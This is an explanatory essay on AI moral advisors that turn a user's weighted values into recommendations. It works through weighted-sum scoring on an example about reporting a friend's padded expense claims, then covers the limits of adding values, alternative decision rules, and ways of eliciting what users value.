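# AI Moral Advisors That Recommend Actions from a User's Ranked Values

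## What these advisors are and what they are meant to fix

An artificial moral advisor is an AI system that gives people moral advice. With one kind, the value-ranking advisor, users tell the software which moral values they hold and how much each one matters, and it recommends the action that fits those values best. Savulescu and Maslen (2015) proposed software of this kind in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, and Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) developed the idea in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*.

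The 2017 paper opens with the example of a person who cares about the environment and wants to recycle an empty cup. She may not know what the cup is made of, or whether waste from the nearest bin reaches an efficient recycling plant, and few people would stop to find out, so the cup often ends up in the wrong bin. Similarly, a supermarket shopper who cares about animals wants genuinely free-range eggs but has no time to check, so she goes by the pictures and colours on the box.

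Each person already holds a moral standard but falls short of it for lack of time and facts. The advisor is meant to fix this kind of failure. Once the owner of the cup had told it that she wanted to protect the environment, it would tell her which bin to use.

### Three ways of falling short

Giubilini and Savulescu divide these failures into three kinds. The first is that people handle information poorly. Sometimes they lack the relevant facts, as with the cup, and sometimes they have the facts but ignore them because of their feelings. For example, people who fear an outcome tend to overestimate its probability.

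People's judgements also stray from their own principles. Committed egalitarians can still have racist intuitions that distort how they judge others. Governments can be inconsistent too. Outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which cause more illness and death, did not. This is probably because sudden, unfamiliar diseases attract more attention than slow, familiar ones.

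Finally, people fail to act on the judgements they reach. Weakness of will is the obvious cause, but physical states also contribute. For example, low blood glucose is associated with more aggression in married couples, presumably even among those who think aggression is wrong.

A donor can fail in all three ways, as in an example from Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), *Rage against the authority machines*. He may give to a charity without knowing how it uses the money. He may choose a charity in his own country because its cause moves him, although the money would do more good elsewhere. Or he may know that he should research charities and give, but spend his spare money on frivolous things.

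Software looks well suited to fixing the first failing, since computers are good at collecting and comparing facts, and fairly well suited to the second, since a program applies fixed criteria the same way every time. The third is harder to fix, because a recommendation does not make anybody act. The early proposals partly address this with sensors. Savulescu and Maslen want the system to monitor physical and environmental factors that affect moral decisions, and Giubilini and Savulescu imagine a device that detects a state likely to lead to aggression and suggests putting off a difficult discussion. That might help someone with a bad temper, but it is less clear how it would help the donor who knows what he ought to give and would rather keep the money.

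### Why software and not drugs

The advisor came out of an older argument about moral enhancement, which means any deliberate attempt to make people act, judge or be motivated better morally, including through schooling and upbringing. The controversy began when some philosophers suggested that these were not enough and that biology could do better. Kudlek (2022), in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, reviews the case made in 2008 by Ingmar Persson and Savulescu, who later proposed the software. They argued that scientific progress can endanger the survival of the species and that human moral psychology has not kept pace with it, because people care far more about the near future and those close to them than about distant strangers or large groups. They also argued that dispositions such as altruism and a sense of justice have biological foundations, so medicine might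 one day strengthen them directly. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, cite as support twin studies in which identical twins were closely alike in how altruistic they were, while fraternal twins were not.

Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, lists some of the candidates for moral enhancement, including serotonin reuptake inhibitors (a class of antidepressant), the wakefulness drug modafinil, the hormone oxytocin, direct intervention in the brain and genetic manipulation. Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, argued more cautiously that some emotions, such as an aversion to certain racial groups or an impulse to violence, interfere with good motives on any plausible moral theory. Someone who freely chose to dampen these emotions with a pill, for good reasons, would probably do nothing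 wrong.

Critics doubted both that such methods would work and that people should use them. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, held that the only reliable methods are socialisation, education, parental supervision and techniques that raise general cognitive ability without singling out moral emotions. Harris also wanted to protect the "freedom to fall", the freedom to choose wrongly, because without it a person earns no credit for choosing well. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, replied that bioenhancement cannot eliminate moral reasoning because it needs that reasoning to be effective. Another worry is that strengthening a good disposition need not make someone a better person. Kudlek cites the suicide bomber, who may be altruistic in devotion to a cause. Lara and Deckers mention harm to health, and free-riders who would take advantage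 if the treatment were optional.

Software looked mild by comparison, because it leaves the body alone and people can use it or ignore it as they do any computer. Giubilini and Savulescu observe that conservative critics of enhancement object mainly to the biomedical means, since nobody opposes making people more moral through good schools. An external program gives those critics much less to object to. Savulescu and Maslen also claim that a system that follows each user's values avoids the common objection that moral enhancement must fail because people cannot agree on a single account of right action.

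Giubilini and Savulescu claim only that the burden of proof moves to the critics. They leave open whether the advisor is preferable to drugs, which they think depends on whether the conservative objections are sound and on the risks of each intervention. Berber (2025), in *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement*, notes that an AI microchip in someone's head would blur the line between the two approaches.

### Judging one's own improvement

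Another argument for an external tool is that people would struggle to tell whether an enhancement had worked. Suppose a drug has raised a woman's empathy. To judge whether her empathy is now at the right level or too high, she has to look inward. Her powers of introspection are limited, and she has to rely on the same dispositions that the drug has changed. She therefore has no independent standpoint from which to check the result, which is called the "bootstrapping problem". Giubilini and Savulescu argue that because an advisor is separate from her, she can assess its recommendation as she would assess anyone else's, without introspection.

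They admit that this does not solve the problem. The advisor works from her criteria, so she checks its advice against the same criteria that produced it. They add, fairly, that anyone who tries to improve by ordinary education is in a similar position. The remaining advantage is that the advice will sometimes surprise her by seeming wrong, and she will then have to reconsider either the values she entered or the intuition that conflicts with the advice. That seems right, but it offers little to a person whose values and intuitions err in the same direction, because the advice will usually look fine to them.

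Such reconsidering aims at what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, the state people reach when they adjust their principles and their particular judgements until the two fit. The equilibrium is narrow if they stay within one moral outlook and wide if they also weigh rival outlooks. Giubilini and Savulescu give the example of a user who wants to be altruistic in a utilitarian way, doing as much good as possible and favouring nobody. The advisor tells her that she should give half her income to charity. She might decide to give a third instead, which is a narrow adjustment. Or she might decide that utilitarianism is too demanding and look at other theories, which moves her towards wide equilibrium.

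### How much the machine decides

The early proposals differ considerably in what they leave to the user. Savulescu and Maslen's 2015 chapter described a system that would monitor, prompt and advise, with a method for scoring options against weighted values. A year later, Klincewicz objected that a system tied to its user's values inherits the user's biases, and proposed a program that would try to persuade people with Kantian or utilitarian arguments. Giubilini and Savulescu then modelled the advisor on the "ideal observer", an imaginary judge with full information and no bias. Users could choose a ready-made version, such as one that Catholic experts had helped to program. Lara and Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant with no list of values or ready-made outlook. It would question the user's moral reasoning without recommending a verdict.

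Writers on moral AI use "weak" and "strong" in two senses. In the first, weak moral AI, the kind Savulescu and Maslen had in mind, gathers and processes data to help people make moral decisions. Strong moral AI, as Klincewicz understands it, would reason about morality at a human level or even be a moral agent. Lara and Deckers instead use "strong" for a system that directs what people believe and do. The first sense concerns a system's ability and the second its authority. A system that reasons very well might only give advice, and a hospital could let a crude scoring program make the final decision. Here "weak" and "strong" refer to ability.

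Lara and Deckers distinguish two kinds of moral enhancement by who makes the decisions. In exhaustive enhancement, people leave moral decisions entirely to a machine. It might control them directly, say through a brain implant, or a political system might punish anyone who departs from its instructions. In auxiliary enhancement, the machine gives advice based on the user's own values, and the user decides. Value-ranking advisors are auxiliary by design, but if a user followed every recommendation without thinking, the result would in practice be close to exhaustive enhancement.

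### What improvement could mean

Much of the disagreement about these advisors comes from different ideas of what moral improvement is. Kudlek's review separates behavioural, cognitive and motivational improvement. For an advisor, behavioural improvement means that the user acts more in line with her values. Cognitive improvement means that she reaches sounder moral conclusions and sees why they hold. Motivational improvement means that she cares more about doing right, even when it goes against her own interests.

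An advisor can improve a user's conduct without improving her judgment or making her care more. Suppose it tells her which bin her cup belongs in, and she puts it there. Her conduct now matches her values, but she judges no better than before unless the software explained its choice and she understood the explanation. She also cares about the environment only as much as she did before.

Philosophers hope for different kinds of improvement. Giubilini and Savulescu mostly promise a closer match between users' conduct and their values, though they also expect some gain in judgement. Lara and Deckers care most about judgement and want users to learn to reason ethically. For Douglas, moral enhancement means better motives, but he expressly does not claim that a person with better motives will necessarily act more morally. Landes and colleagues also put motives first. On their view, someone who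 does the right thing by luck or from fear of punishment has not become a better person. A similar distinction recurs in the debate over drugs, where Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, discusses the difference between ensuring an improvement in morality and simply making people more motivated to be moral.

Improving people in one way can even make them worse in another. People with cruel values who begin to act on them more consistently have improved only in the first sense, and Berber doubts that this counts as moral enhancement. So an experiment in which people keep to their stated values more often after taking advice would support one claim for the advisor, but not the claims about judgement and motives.

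The main dispute about value-ranking advisors is whether they encourage moral deference or moral deskilling. Moral deference is holding a moral belief because an adviser says so, without grasping the reasons for it. Landes and colleagues give a non-moral example of deference, in which a woman believes it is raining because a friend told her so. If he had pointed at the window instead, she could have seen the rain for herself. Moral deskilling is the loss of moral judgement through lack of practice, much as drivers who always follow satellite navigation get worse at finding their own way.

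### Moral advice from general chatbots

As late as 2025, Berber knew of no tool built specifically for moral enhancement and described all the proposals as speculative. Giubilini and Savulescu mention a related phone app from the American Humane Eating Project that finds restaurants serving vegan, vegetarian or humanely raised food. Lara and Deckers describe a closer example, an app from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University. Its users consider how an action would affect the people concerned in terms of utility, rights, justice, the common good and virtue, then rank those criteria by their relevance to the case. The app uses a score to advise them whether to change the plan.

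People have begun to take moral questions to general-purpose chatbots. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of weekly ChatGPT users at 900 million in early 2026. Even a small share of them would be a very large number of people, but the share who do this is hard to estimate. Zheng and colleagues asked 695 American adults how often they sought moral advice from a chatbot, on a scale from never to once a day or more. More religious people did so more often, and this difference was mainly associated with a general habit of seeking moral advice from many sources. At least some users seem to treat the chatbot as one adviser among several.

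Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) draws on a random sample of a million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot. In roughly 6% of them, people wanted guidance on what they themselves should do. Health, careers, relationships and money accounted for 76% of these conversations, and the rest covered ethics and other subjects such as parenting and spirituality. More of the conversations probably involved moral questions than the ethics category shows, because the classifier filed each one under its most prominent topic, and a question about whether to report a dishonest boss could easily be filed under careers. A poll by Elon University and The Washington Post, which Newsday reported in 2026, found that 27% of Americans take personal, emotional or social queries to chatbots, but that category also includes entertainment and romantic chat.

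Few of these systems work from ranked values. Users can tell a chatbot which values matter to them and how much, but they do not have to, and most people asking about a dishonest boss would describe the problem without ranking their values.

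## How ranked values become a recommendation

The advisor proposed by Savulescu and Maslen starts by showing the user a long list of values and asking which of them guide her. Klincewicz quotes the nine they suggested as a start: other people's autonomy, benevolence (helping others), non-malevolence (not harming them), justice or fairness, legality, environmental protection, family and other significant relationships, keeping duties and promises, and maximising net utility (ensuring that overall benefits outweigh overall costs).

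She then gives each value a weight from 0 to 1. Someone who cares a great deal about not harming others, a bit about the law and not at all about the environment might enter 1, 0.5 and 0. When she has a decision to make, the software scores each option on each value, from 1 if the option fully upholds the value to -1 if it fully compromises it. The software then adjusts each score according to the value's weight and uses the results to suggest the best course of action.

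In the passage that Klincewicz quotes, Savulescu and Maslen do not spell out how the software combines the weighted scores. The simplest reading is that it adds them up and recommends the option with the highest total:

S(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ × sᵢ(a)

Here a is one of the options, and i stands for each value on the list in turn. The weight of value i is wᵢ, and option a's score on that value is sᵢ(a). The software multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results (Σ) to get the option's total, S(a).

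The idea is much older than computers. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a manual for public bodies in Britain, reprints a 1772 letter in which Benjamin Franklin told Joseph Priestley how to make a difficult decision. Franklin listed the reasons for and against in two columns, estimated their weights and struck out those that balanced, so one strong reason in favour could cancel two weaker ones against. He called this "Moral or Prudential Algebra", though he admitted that nobody can weigh reasons with the precision of algebra. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) gives officials the same formula for comparing policies or projects, but with the weights scaled to add up to 1, which changes the totals and leaves the order of the options the same.

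### A friend's expense claims

Suppose a user finds out that a friend at work is padding his expense claims. She can report him, talk to him first or stay silent. Four of her values are relevant, and the table gives them invented weights and scores. How software could arrive at such scores is a separate problem.

| Value | Weight | Report him | Talk to him first | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
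| Fairness | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | -0.7 |
| Not harming | 0.8 | -0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Relationships | 0.7 | -0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Legality | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 | -0.6 |
| **Total** | | **0.19** | **0.63** | **-0.65** |

For reporting, the sum is 0.72 - 0.40 - 0.63 + 0.50 = 0.19. Reporting is the best option for fairness and legality, but the harm to the friend and the friendship cancels most of that gain. Talking to him first doesn't score very well or badly on any value, but its total of 0.63 is easily the highest, so the advisor would tell her to talk to him.

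The totals only compare the options on the list. If nobody had thought of talking to the friend, the advisor would have recommended reporting him. If every option were terrible, it would still recommend the least bad one. *Multi-criteria analysis* points out that the top-scoring option may still do more harm than good, in which case it would be better to do nothing. The list should therefore always include doing nothing, which here means staying silent.

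### Why the order of values is not enough

A second user has the same friend and ranks the same four values in the same order, but she gives fairness a weight of 1.0, not harming 0.3, relationships 0.25 and legality 0.2. With the same scores as before, reporting now gets 0.625, talking 0.50 and silence -0.72, so the advisor recommends that she report him.

Both users would rank fairness first, then avoiding harm, then relationships, then the law. They get different advice because the first user values fairness only slightly more than the rest, while the second values it far more. An advisor that adds up scores therefore needs a measure of how much each value matters, which is harder to find out than the order. The Government Analysis Function notes that people's answers are much more repeatable when they rank things than when they rate them directly.

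An advisor that knew only the order of the user's values could rule out silence but could not choose between the other two options. Talking scores 1.1 higher than silence on fairness and higher on every other value except relationships, where it scores 0.2 lower. Talking therefore gets a higher total than silence for anyone who gives fairness at least as much weight as relationships, whatever the exact weights.

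*Multi-criteria analysis* also describes a way to turn an order into weights, by Edwards and Barron, which takes the centre of all the sets of weights that fit the order. For four values this gives roughly 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06. With these weights talking scores 0.27 and reporting 0.21, which suits the first user but not the second. In simulations the method found the best option 75 to 85 per cent of the time, and when it missed, the option it chose was on average only 2 per cent worse. That is good enough for drawing up a shortlist, but less reassuring for someone deciding whether to report a friend, because the two leading options could have similar totals and very different consequences for the friend.

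### What adding up assumes

Adding up the scores assumes that a large enough gain on some values can make up for any loss on another. Suppose the friend's employer is lenient, so that reporting him would do him no harm and might help him, and reporting's score on not harming rises from -0.5 to 0.1. For the first user, the total for reporting then rises to 0.67 and overtakes the total for talking, even though reporting would damage the friendship as much as before.

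People make trade-offs like this all the time, for example when they buy fairly traded coffee that comes in wasteful packaging. But some users will think that certain things, such as betraying a friend, are wrong whatever the benefit. *Multi-criteria analysis* says that most public decisions allow trade-offs between criteria, but that trade-offs may be unacceptable where ethical issues are central. Most questions people would ask a moral advisor are centrally about ethical issues.

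The sum also goes wrong if two values overlap, because the same good then counts twice. Suppose a user has to choose between a shift at a food bank and her sister's birthday party. She gives relationships a weight of 0.9 and benevolence 0.6. The shift scores -0.2 on relationships and 0.9 on benevolence, while the party scores 0.6 and 0.1, so the party wins by 0.60 to 0.36. Then she notices net utility on the list and gives it 0.6 too. The software again scores the shift 0.9 and the party 0.1, because net utility and benevolence both count the meals that the shift would provide to hungry people. Now the shift wins by 0.90 to 0.66, although neither option has changed.

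Savulescu and Maslen's list of nine values makes it easy to count the same concern more than once. Benevolence, not harming and net utility all concern how well people fare, so a user who gave every value a weight of 1 would count people's welfare about three times and fairness once. A strict utilitarian can avoid the problem by giving net utility a weight of 1 and everything else 0. Giubilini and Savulescu propose much the same using expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. Their advisor would consider only expected utility for a strict utilitarian. For other users, it would weigh expected utility against their other criteria, such as religious ones, and the problem of overlapping values would remain.

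Whether two values overlap also depends on the person. *Multi-criteria analysis* gives the example of a drug company that judges new compounds by their commercial value and by the medical need they would meet. These criteria may overlap, since a drug for a common and serious disease should sell well. To test this, the company can imagine two compounds that differ only in that one meets a greater need. If it prefers that one, it values medical need apart from the money. Similarly, an advisor could ask whether the user would rather help someone in person even if it did no more good overall. If she would, benevolence and net utility are at least partly separate values for her. If she has no preference, the advisor should remove one of them from the list.

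A further assumption is that each value counts for the same amount regardless of the others. The official guides call this preference independence. *Multi-criteria analysis* gives the example of a trifle, where the assumption fails because enjoyment depends on the proportions of jelly, custard and sponge. Adding up the amounts will not predict which trifle someone likes best. Philosophers have made the same point about value in general. *The Significance of Value Additivity* cites G. E. Moore's "organic unities", wholes whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. For example, mediocre footballers who play well together may beat a team of brilliant individualists.

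Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity* shows that in some cases no choice of weights gives the right answer. In an example from John Horty, a person is deciding whether to go for a run. Heat and rain are each a reason not to run, but together they are not so bad, because the rain cools her down. In an extreme version, she should run if it is both hot and raining, or neither, and otherwise stay at home. Suppose each condition counts as 1 if it holds and -1 if it does not, heat has weight w₁ and rain has weight w₂, and a weighted total of zero or more means that she should run. The total must then be negative on a hot, dry day, so w₁ - w₂ < 0, and on a cool, wet day, so -w₁ + w₂ < 0. Adding these inequalities gives 0 < 0, which is impossible. Raising the cut-off above zero can give the right answer on both of these days, but then the answer is wrong on a hot, wet day, a cool, dry day,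 or both.

Moral reasons can interact in the same way. The first user might think that friendship is a reason to keep quiet about the expense claims, but only while nobody else is under suspicion. If a junior colleague were about to take the blame, friendship would no longer be a reason at all. The Government Analysis Function tells officials to listen for "it depends" when they ask people about their preferences, because it often means that two criteria interact. People would probably say it a lot in conversations about morality.

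Those who favour adding can reply that the basic reason against the run is how uncomfortable it would be, which is a single factor, rather than heat and rain separately. Keeling thinks this reply is reasonable for cases like the run. An advisor could similarly lower silence's score on relationships whenever somebody else would take the blame. This makes it possible to keep adding, but it moves the difficult moral judgement from the weights, which the user entered, to the scores, which the software supplies.

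Keeling himself objects that the simple model cannot cover both cases where either of two reasons is enough to justify an act and cases where both are needed. This seems less of a problem for an advisor, because it compares the totals of several options, whereas in Keeling's model an act is right if its total passes a fixed threshold.

Another possible repair is to let the weights change with the situation. *Accounting for Context* (2026) argues that context should affect how much each ethical theory counts when software combines their verdicts on an action. With fixed weights above zero, an option that is better on every value always gets the higher total, but with shifting weights it may not. Suppose one option scores 0.6 and 0.3 on two values and another scores 0.5 and 0.2. If the circumstances of the first call for weights of 0.1 and 0.9, and those of the second for 0.9 and 0.1, the totals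 are 0.33 and 0.47, and the worse option wins. *Accounting for Context* takes such results as a reason to rethink the usual standards for combining preferences, though most users would more likely ignore the advice.

According to *Multi-criteria analysis*, simple weighted sums have a good record of helping people with many sorts of decision, and anyone can check the arithmetic. But the Government Analysis Function reports that British policy on public spending allows the method only for narrowing a long list of options, and that officials must use other methods once they have a shortlist.

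### Strict rankings, tiers and floors

A designer who dislikes trade-offs could have the advisor apply a strict ranking. It would compare the options on the user's top value alone and use the next value only to break a tie. Decision analysts call this lexicographic ordering, because dictionaries order words the same way. Reporting the friend scores 0.8 on fairness and talking scores 0.4, so the advisor would tell both users to report, despite their different weights.

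That may suit someone who puts fairness before everything else. It is too rigid for most people, because exact ties are rare, so the lower values would hardly ever count. If talking scored 0.79 on fairness and reporting 0.80, the advisor would recommend reporting, even though it would probably end the friendship. *Multi-criteria analysis* says that the method has contributed little to public decision-making.

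*Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS* (Badea, 2021) proposes grouping values into tiers. A higher tier always takes priority over a lower one, but values in the same tier can be traded off. In Badea's example, Hal is a diabetic who has lost his insulin and urgently needs some. He could take it from the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. Taking it is good for Hal's life but bad for Carla's life and property. If Hal puts only his own life in the top tier, the system recommends taking the insulin. If he puts both lives there, they cancel out, and the system recommends leaving the insulin because taking it harms Carla's property. Hal can also weight values within a tier. If he gave his own life a weight of 1 and Carla's 0.9, the system would again recommend taking the insulin.

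Weighted tiers produce the same recommendations as the full sum in the expense claims example, with fairness and not harming in the top tier. The first user should talk to her friend (0.44 against 0.32), and the second should report him (0.65 against 0.43).

Badea considers it a strength that different rules can produce very different results, because the system can then represent many moral outlooks. It is also a problem for a value-ranking advisor, because a user could enter her values carefully and still get the opposite advice due to a rule she never chose and may not know about. Designers could let her choose the rule, but someone who has never thought about lexicographic ordering is unlikely to have a view on it.

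A floor is easier to understand. The user sets a minimum score for a value, and the advisor rules out any option that scores below it, then adds up the scores for the remaining options. If both users set a floor of -0.8 for relationships, the advisor would rule out reporting and tell both of them to talk to the friend. Users choose their own floors, unlike moral filters, which the designers fix for everyone.

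Floors also have faults. An option that scores -0.79 passes and one that scores -0.81 fails, although nobody can judge damage to a friendship that precisely. In a real dilemma every option may fall below some floor, which leaves the user without advice when she most needs it. *Multi-criteria analysis* adds that floors work best when people set them independently of the options, as with a safety standard. Someone who sets a floor after seeing the scores may be picking the winner without realising it. Even so, a weighted sum with a few floors seems the most sensible of these methods for moral advice, because it allows ordinary trade-offs but rules out those the user finds unacceptable.

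### When the advisor should not choose

The second user was advised to report her friend because reporting scored 0.125 higher than talking. If she had given relationships a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.25, talking would have scored higher, by 0.53 to 0.49. Few people could say with confidence that their friendships deserve a weight of 0.25 rather than 0.4. The first user's advice is less sensitive to the exact weight she gives relationships, which would have to fall from 0.7 to below 0.3 before reporting scored higher.

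An advisor could therefore abstain when the totals are close. A fixed margin, say 0.15, would be simple but arbitrary. A better rule would let the user give a range for each weight and recommend an option only if it wins under every combination of weights in those ranges. *Multi-criteria analysis* describes methods of this kind. If no option always wins, the advisor can show the user the options that remain and tell her which weight the choice depends on.

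However, some choices may be hard for reasons other than close totals. The Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* explains that the philosopher Ruth Chang rejects the assumption that one option must always be better than, worse than or equal to another. Two very different careers, for example, may be "on a par". One sign of this is that a small improvement does not settle the choice. If the careers were exactly equal, adding £100 a year to one salary would make that career better, but most people torn between the two would still be torn.

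When two options are on a par, neither is better and they are not equal. A weighted sum cannot represent this, because any two scores are either equal or one is higher. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) similarly argues that AI agents that pursue several objectives at once by optimising are structurally unable to identify options that cannot be measured against each other. Chang told the student newspaper Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026) that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts their value. She wants designers to teach AI models to recognise hard choices and hand them over to people.

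Some existing methods can leave a pair of options unranked. *Surrogate Weight Research* mentions the ÉLECTRE and PROMÉTHÉE families, which use thresholds, vetoes or "outranking" to stop a good result on one criterion from making up for a bad one on another. According to *Multi-criteria analysis*, one option outranks another if it does better on enough important criteria and not much worse on any. If neither outranks the other, the method can classify them as incomparable.

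In the first user's case, talking scores higher than reporting on not harming and relationships, which together carry 52 per cent of the weight. But talking scores 0.9 lower on legality, and reporting scores 1.1 lower on relationships. If a gap of 0.8 on any value is enough for a veto, neither option outranks the other, so the decision is hard even though the totals made it look easy. If a veto requires a gap of 1.0 and a bare majority of the weight is enough, talking wins. *Multi-criteria analysis* says that such arbitrary settings are the main worry about these methods.

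An advisor that abstained whenever a user's values conflict would not be much use, because people will mostly consult it in those cases. But it could still help by ruling out bad options. In the expense case, it could tell the user that silence fits her values poorly and that the choice among the other options depends on how much she is willing to risk the friendship.

### What the user sees

Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that the advisor could give only the best option or rank all the options by how well they comply with the user's standards. The ranked list is more informative, because a user who sees only "talk to him first" does not learn whether reporting was a close second or a poor fit.

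Showing where each total comes from, as the Government Analysis Function does with stacked bars, would help more. The first user would see that reporting gains 0.72 from fairness and 0.50 from legality, and loses 0.40 through harm and 0.63 through damage to the friendship. She might then object that the friendship is stronger than the software estimated, or that she does not want it to count so heavily when money is missing. The final advice alone would give her nothing specific to disagree with.

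No way of showing the results is neutral. *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) points out that the order and presentation of options affect how people reason, and that a system has to present them in some format. Users may simply choose the top option. Listing the options in random order would reduce this, but would also hide the ranking the user asked for.

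### Learning weights from behaviour

According to Klincewicz, the 2015 system could also adjust its settings to match what the user does. If the user acts in a way that puts legality before fairness, the system will do the same in future. This makes some sense, because people may enter the weights they would like to have, and months of choices could show that a value matters less to them than they thought. O'Neill and colleagues list observing people's choices, surveys and direct questions as ways a system might learn their values, though they call current efforts very rudimentary.

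But the advisor is meant for people who fall short of their own standards, and their behaviour is poor evidence of what they value. Suppose the first user agrees she should talk to her friend, but dreads the conversation and says nothing. If the system assumes she acted on her values, it has to find weights that make silence the best option. Even with relationships at 1 and the other two values at 0, fairness would have to drop from 0.9 to below about 0.18. The system would then represent her as hardly caring about fairness, when she does care but was afraid to speak. The next time a colleague cheated, it might advise her to keep quiet, and if she did, it would treat her silence as further evidence for the new weights.

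A failure may also have a cause that no weight represents, such as fear of an awkward conversation. Klincewicz describes a man, John, who sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese person and does not report it because he is prejudiced against Chinese people. If the system changed his weights for justice and benevolence, John would protest that he cares a great deal about both, but that Chinese people do not count in certain situations. He would be sincere, and in a sense correct that he cares about both values, since the fault is in whom he applies them to.

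A better system would ask the user before changing a weight. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that an assistant could point out conflicts between a person's moral outlook and her actions, so she can think about which values she wants to endorse. After the silence about the expense claims, the advisor could ask the user whether she had changed her mind about fairness or had just found the conversation too hard. It should change the weight only if she had changed her mind. If the conversation was too hard, it should perhaps help her plan what to say to him.

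## Finding out what the user values

An advisor needs initial weights for the user's values before it can assess whether any of them should change. The user can weight a list of values, answer questions about cases, pick a ready-made moral outlook, or let a language model infer her values from what she has written and done.

### Weighting a list

Savulescu and Maslen's system stores only the weights the user gave to the values on its list, so she can read them at any time and correct any that look wrong.

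A list of suggested values can leave out something the user cares about. The nine that Klincewicz quotes do not mention animals or honesty, so a shopper who wants free-range eggs would have to rely on "helping others", which might not cover hens. Savulescu and Maslen did not mean the list to be complete, and designers could lengthen it, although a longer list is more likely to contain values that overlap.

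The words on the list are also vague. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes three things that people might mean by honesty. One person tries never to claim more than the evidence supports. Another takes care not to be misunderstood and invites the listener to reply. A third wants to speak from the heart even when it is risky. All three might give honesty a weight of 0.9, and an advisor would treat them as if they agreed.

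Finally, a user who gives every value a high weight tells the advisor very little about the values' relative importance, which is what matters when they conflict.

### How psychologists measure priorities

Psychologists also need to find out what people value, and one of their standard tools is a questionnaire by Shalom Schwartz. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) describes the revised version, which has 57 short portraits of people, three for each of 19 values. Respondents rate how similar each person is to them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me), so they never have to say how much they value "benevolence" in the abstract.

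Schwartz arranges the 19 values in a circle. Neighbouring values tend to go together, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. The circle has four broad parts: openness to change (such as independence and new experiences), self-enhancement (achievement and power), conservation (security and tradition) and self-transcendence (care for other people and for nature). The first two have a personal focus, and the last two have a social focus.

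Some people give higher ratings to everything than others do. Someone who rates every portrait 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates every portrait 3, because neither puts any value above another. Schwartz therefore recommends subtracting each person's average rating from their rating for each value. Suppose one woman rates caring for friends 6 and her average is 5.5, while another rates it 5 and her average is 3.5. Their adjusted scores are 0.5 and 1.5, so caring for friends is a higher priority for the second woman, even though she rated it lower.

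An advisor could use the portraits, but it could not use the adjusted scores as weights. Any value that a user rated below her own average would get a negative weight, so options would score higher for compromising it. Subtracting the average also changes the ratios between weights, which matter in a weighted sum. Weights of 0.9 and 0.8 make two values count almost equally, but if the user's average is 0.7, subtracting it leaves 0.2 and 0.1, and one value then counts twice as much as the other. It would be simpler to give the user 100 points to divide among the values, so that she could raise one only by lowering another.

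### Answering questions about cases

Giubilini and Savulescu point out that most people have no moral theory they could state, and some have never heard the words "utilitarian" or "Kantian". They suggest that the advisor could ask a user what she thinks is right in various situations, record her answers and work out rules that suit her. They cite earlier work by Anderson and colleagues as a model. In a simple version, the advisor asks a user looking for a restaurant whether animal welfare or fair trade should count, then records her answer as a principle and applies it to later choices. It might also store the principles of people close to her and remind her when she books a table that her partner is vegetarian.

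Several rules can fit the same answers. Suppose a user says she would keep quiet about a friend who faked an illness to get a day off, but would report a stranger who stole from the till. The system might infer that she protects her friends, or that she overlooks minor offences. If a friend stole from the till, the system would tell her to keep quiet under the first rule and to report him under the second. It could find out which rule is right by asking about a stranger who faked an illness, but real situations differ in many ways at once, and each difference needs more questions.

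Researchers often handle this by asking people to choose between many pairs of options and then calculating the weights that best explain their choices. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, did so with pairs of imaginary patients who both needed the same kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many years of life they would gain and how many people depended on them. The calculation uses the Bradley-Terry model:

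ln(P(A) / P(B)) = Σᵢ βᵢ × (Aᵢ - Bᵢ)

P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that the person chooses patient A and patient B. Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the two patients' scores on feature i, such as years of life gained, and βᵢ is the weight she gives that feature. The advisor's weighted sum uses weights to work out a choice. The researchers do the reverse and infer the weights from the person's choices.

In the model, a person is more likely to choose the patient with the higher total, but not certain to. If the totals are equal, each patient has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. If A's total is higher by 1, A's chance is about 73 per cent, and if it is higher by 3, about 95 per cent. So a person whose weights never changed would still sometimes answer the same question differently, mostly when the totals were close.

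### Choosing a ready-made outlook

A user could skip the questions and choose a ready-made version of the advisor, such as a Catholic or utilitarian one. Giubilini and Savulescu intend this option for people who want to be good Catholics but do not know which principles apply in a given situation. The system stores the experts' principles but little about the user beyond her choice of version.

Choosing an existing doctrine, such as Catholicism, requires the least effort from the user, and the principles don't depend on her mood on the day she sets up the advisor. But Catholics disagree about a great deal, and she may not know whose interpretation she has chosen. She might also accept most of the doctrine but not all of it. If the advisor gave her no way to record the exceptions, it would follow the doctrine even where she disagreed with it.

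### The objection that values are not fixed

All of these methods assume that the user already has values and the software only needs to record them. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, argue that this is a mistake about human psychology, because people rarely operate on one stable and consistent moral system. They direct the objection mainly at Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor but also apply it to the 2015 list of weights, which they consider somewhat more realistic because it allows for competing values.

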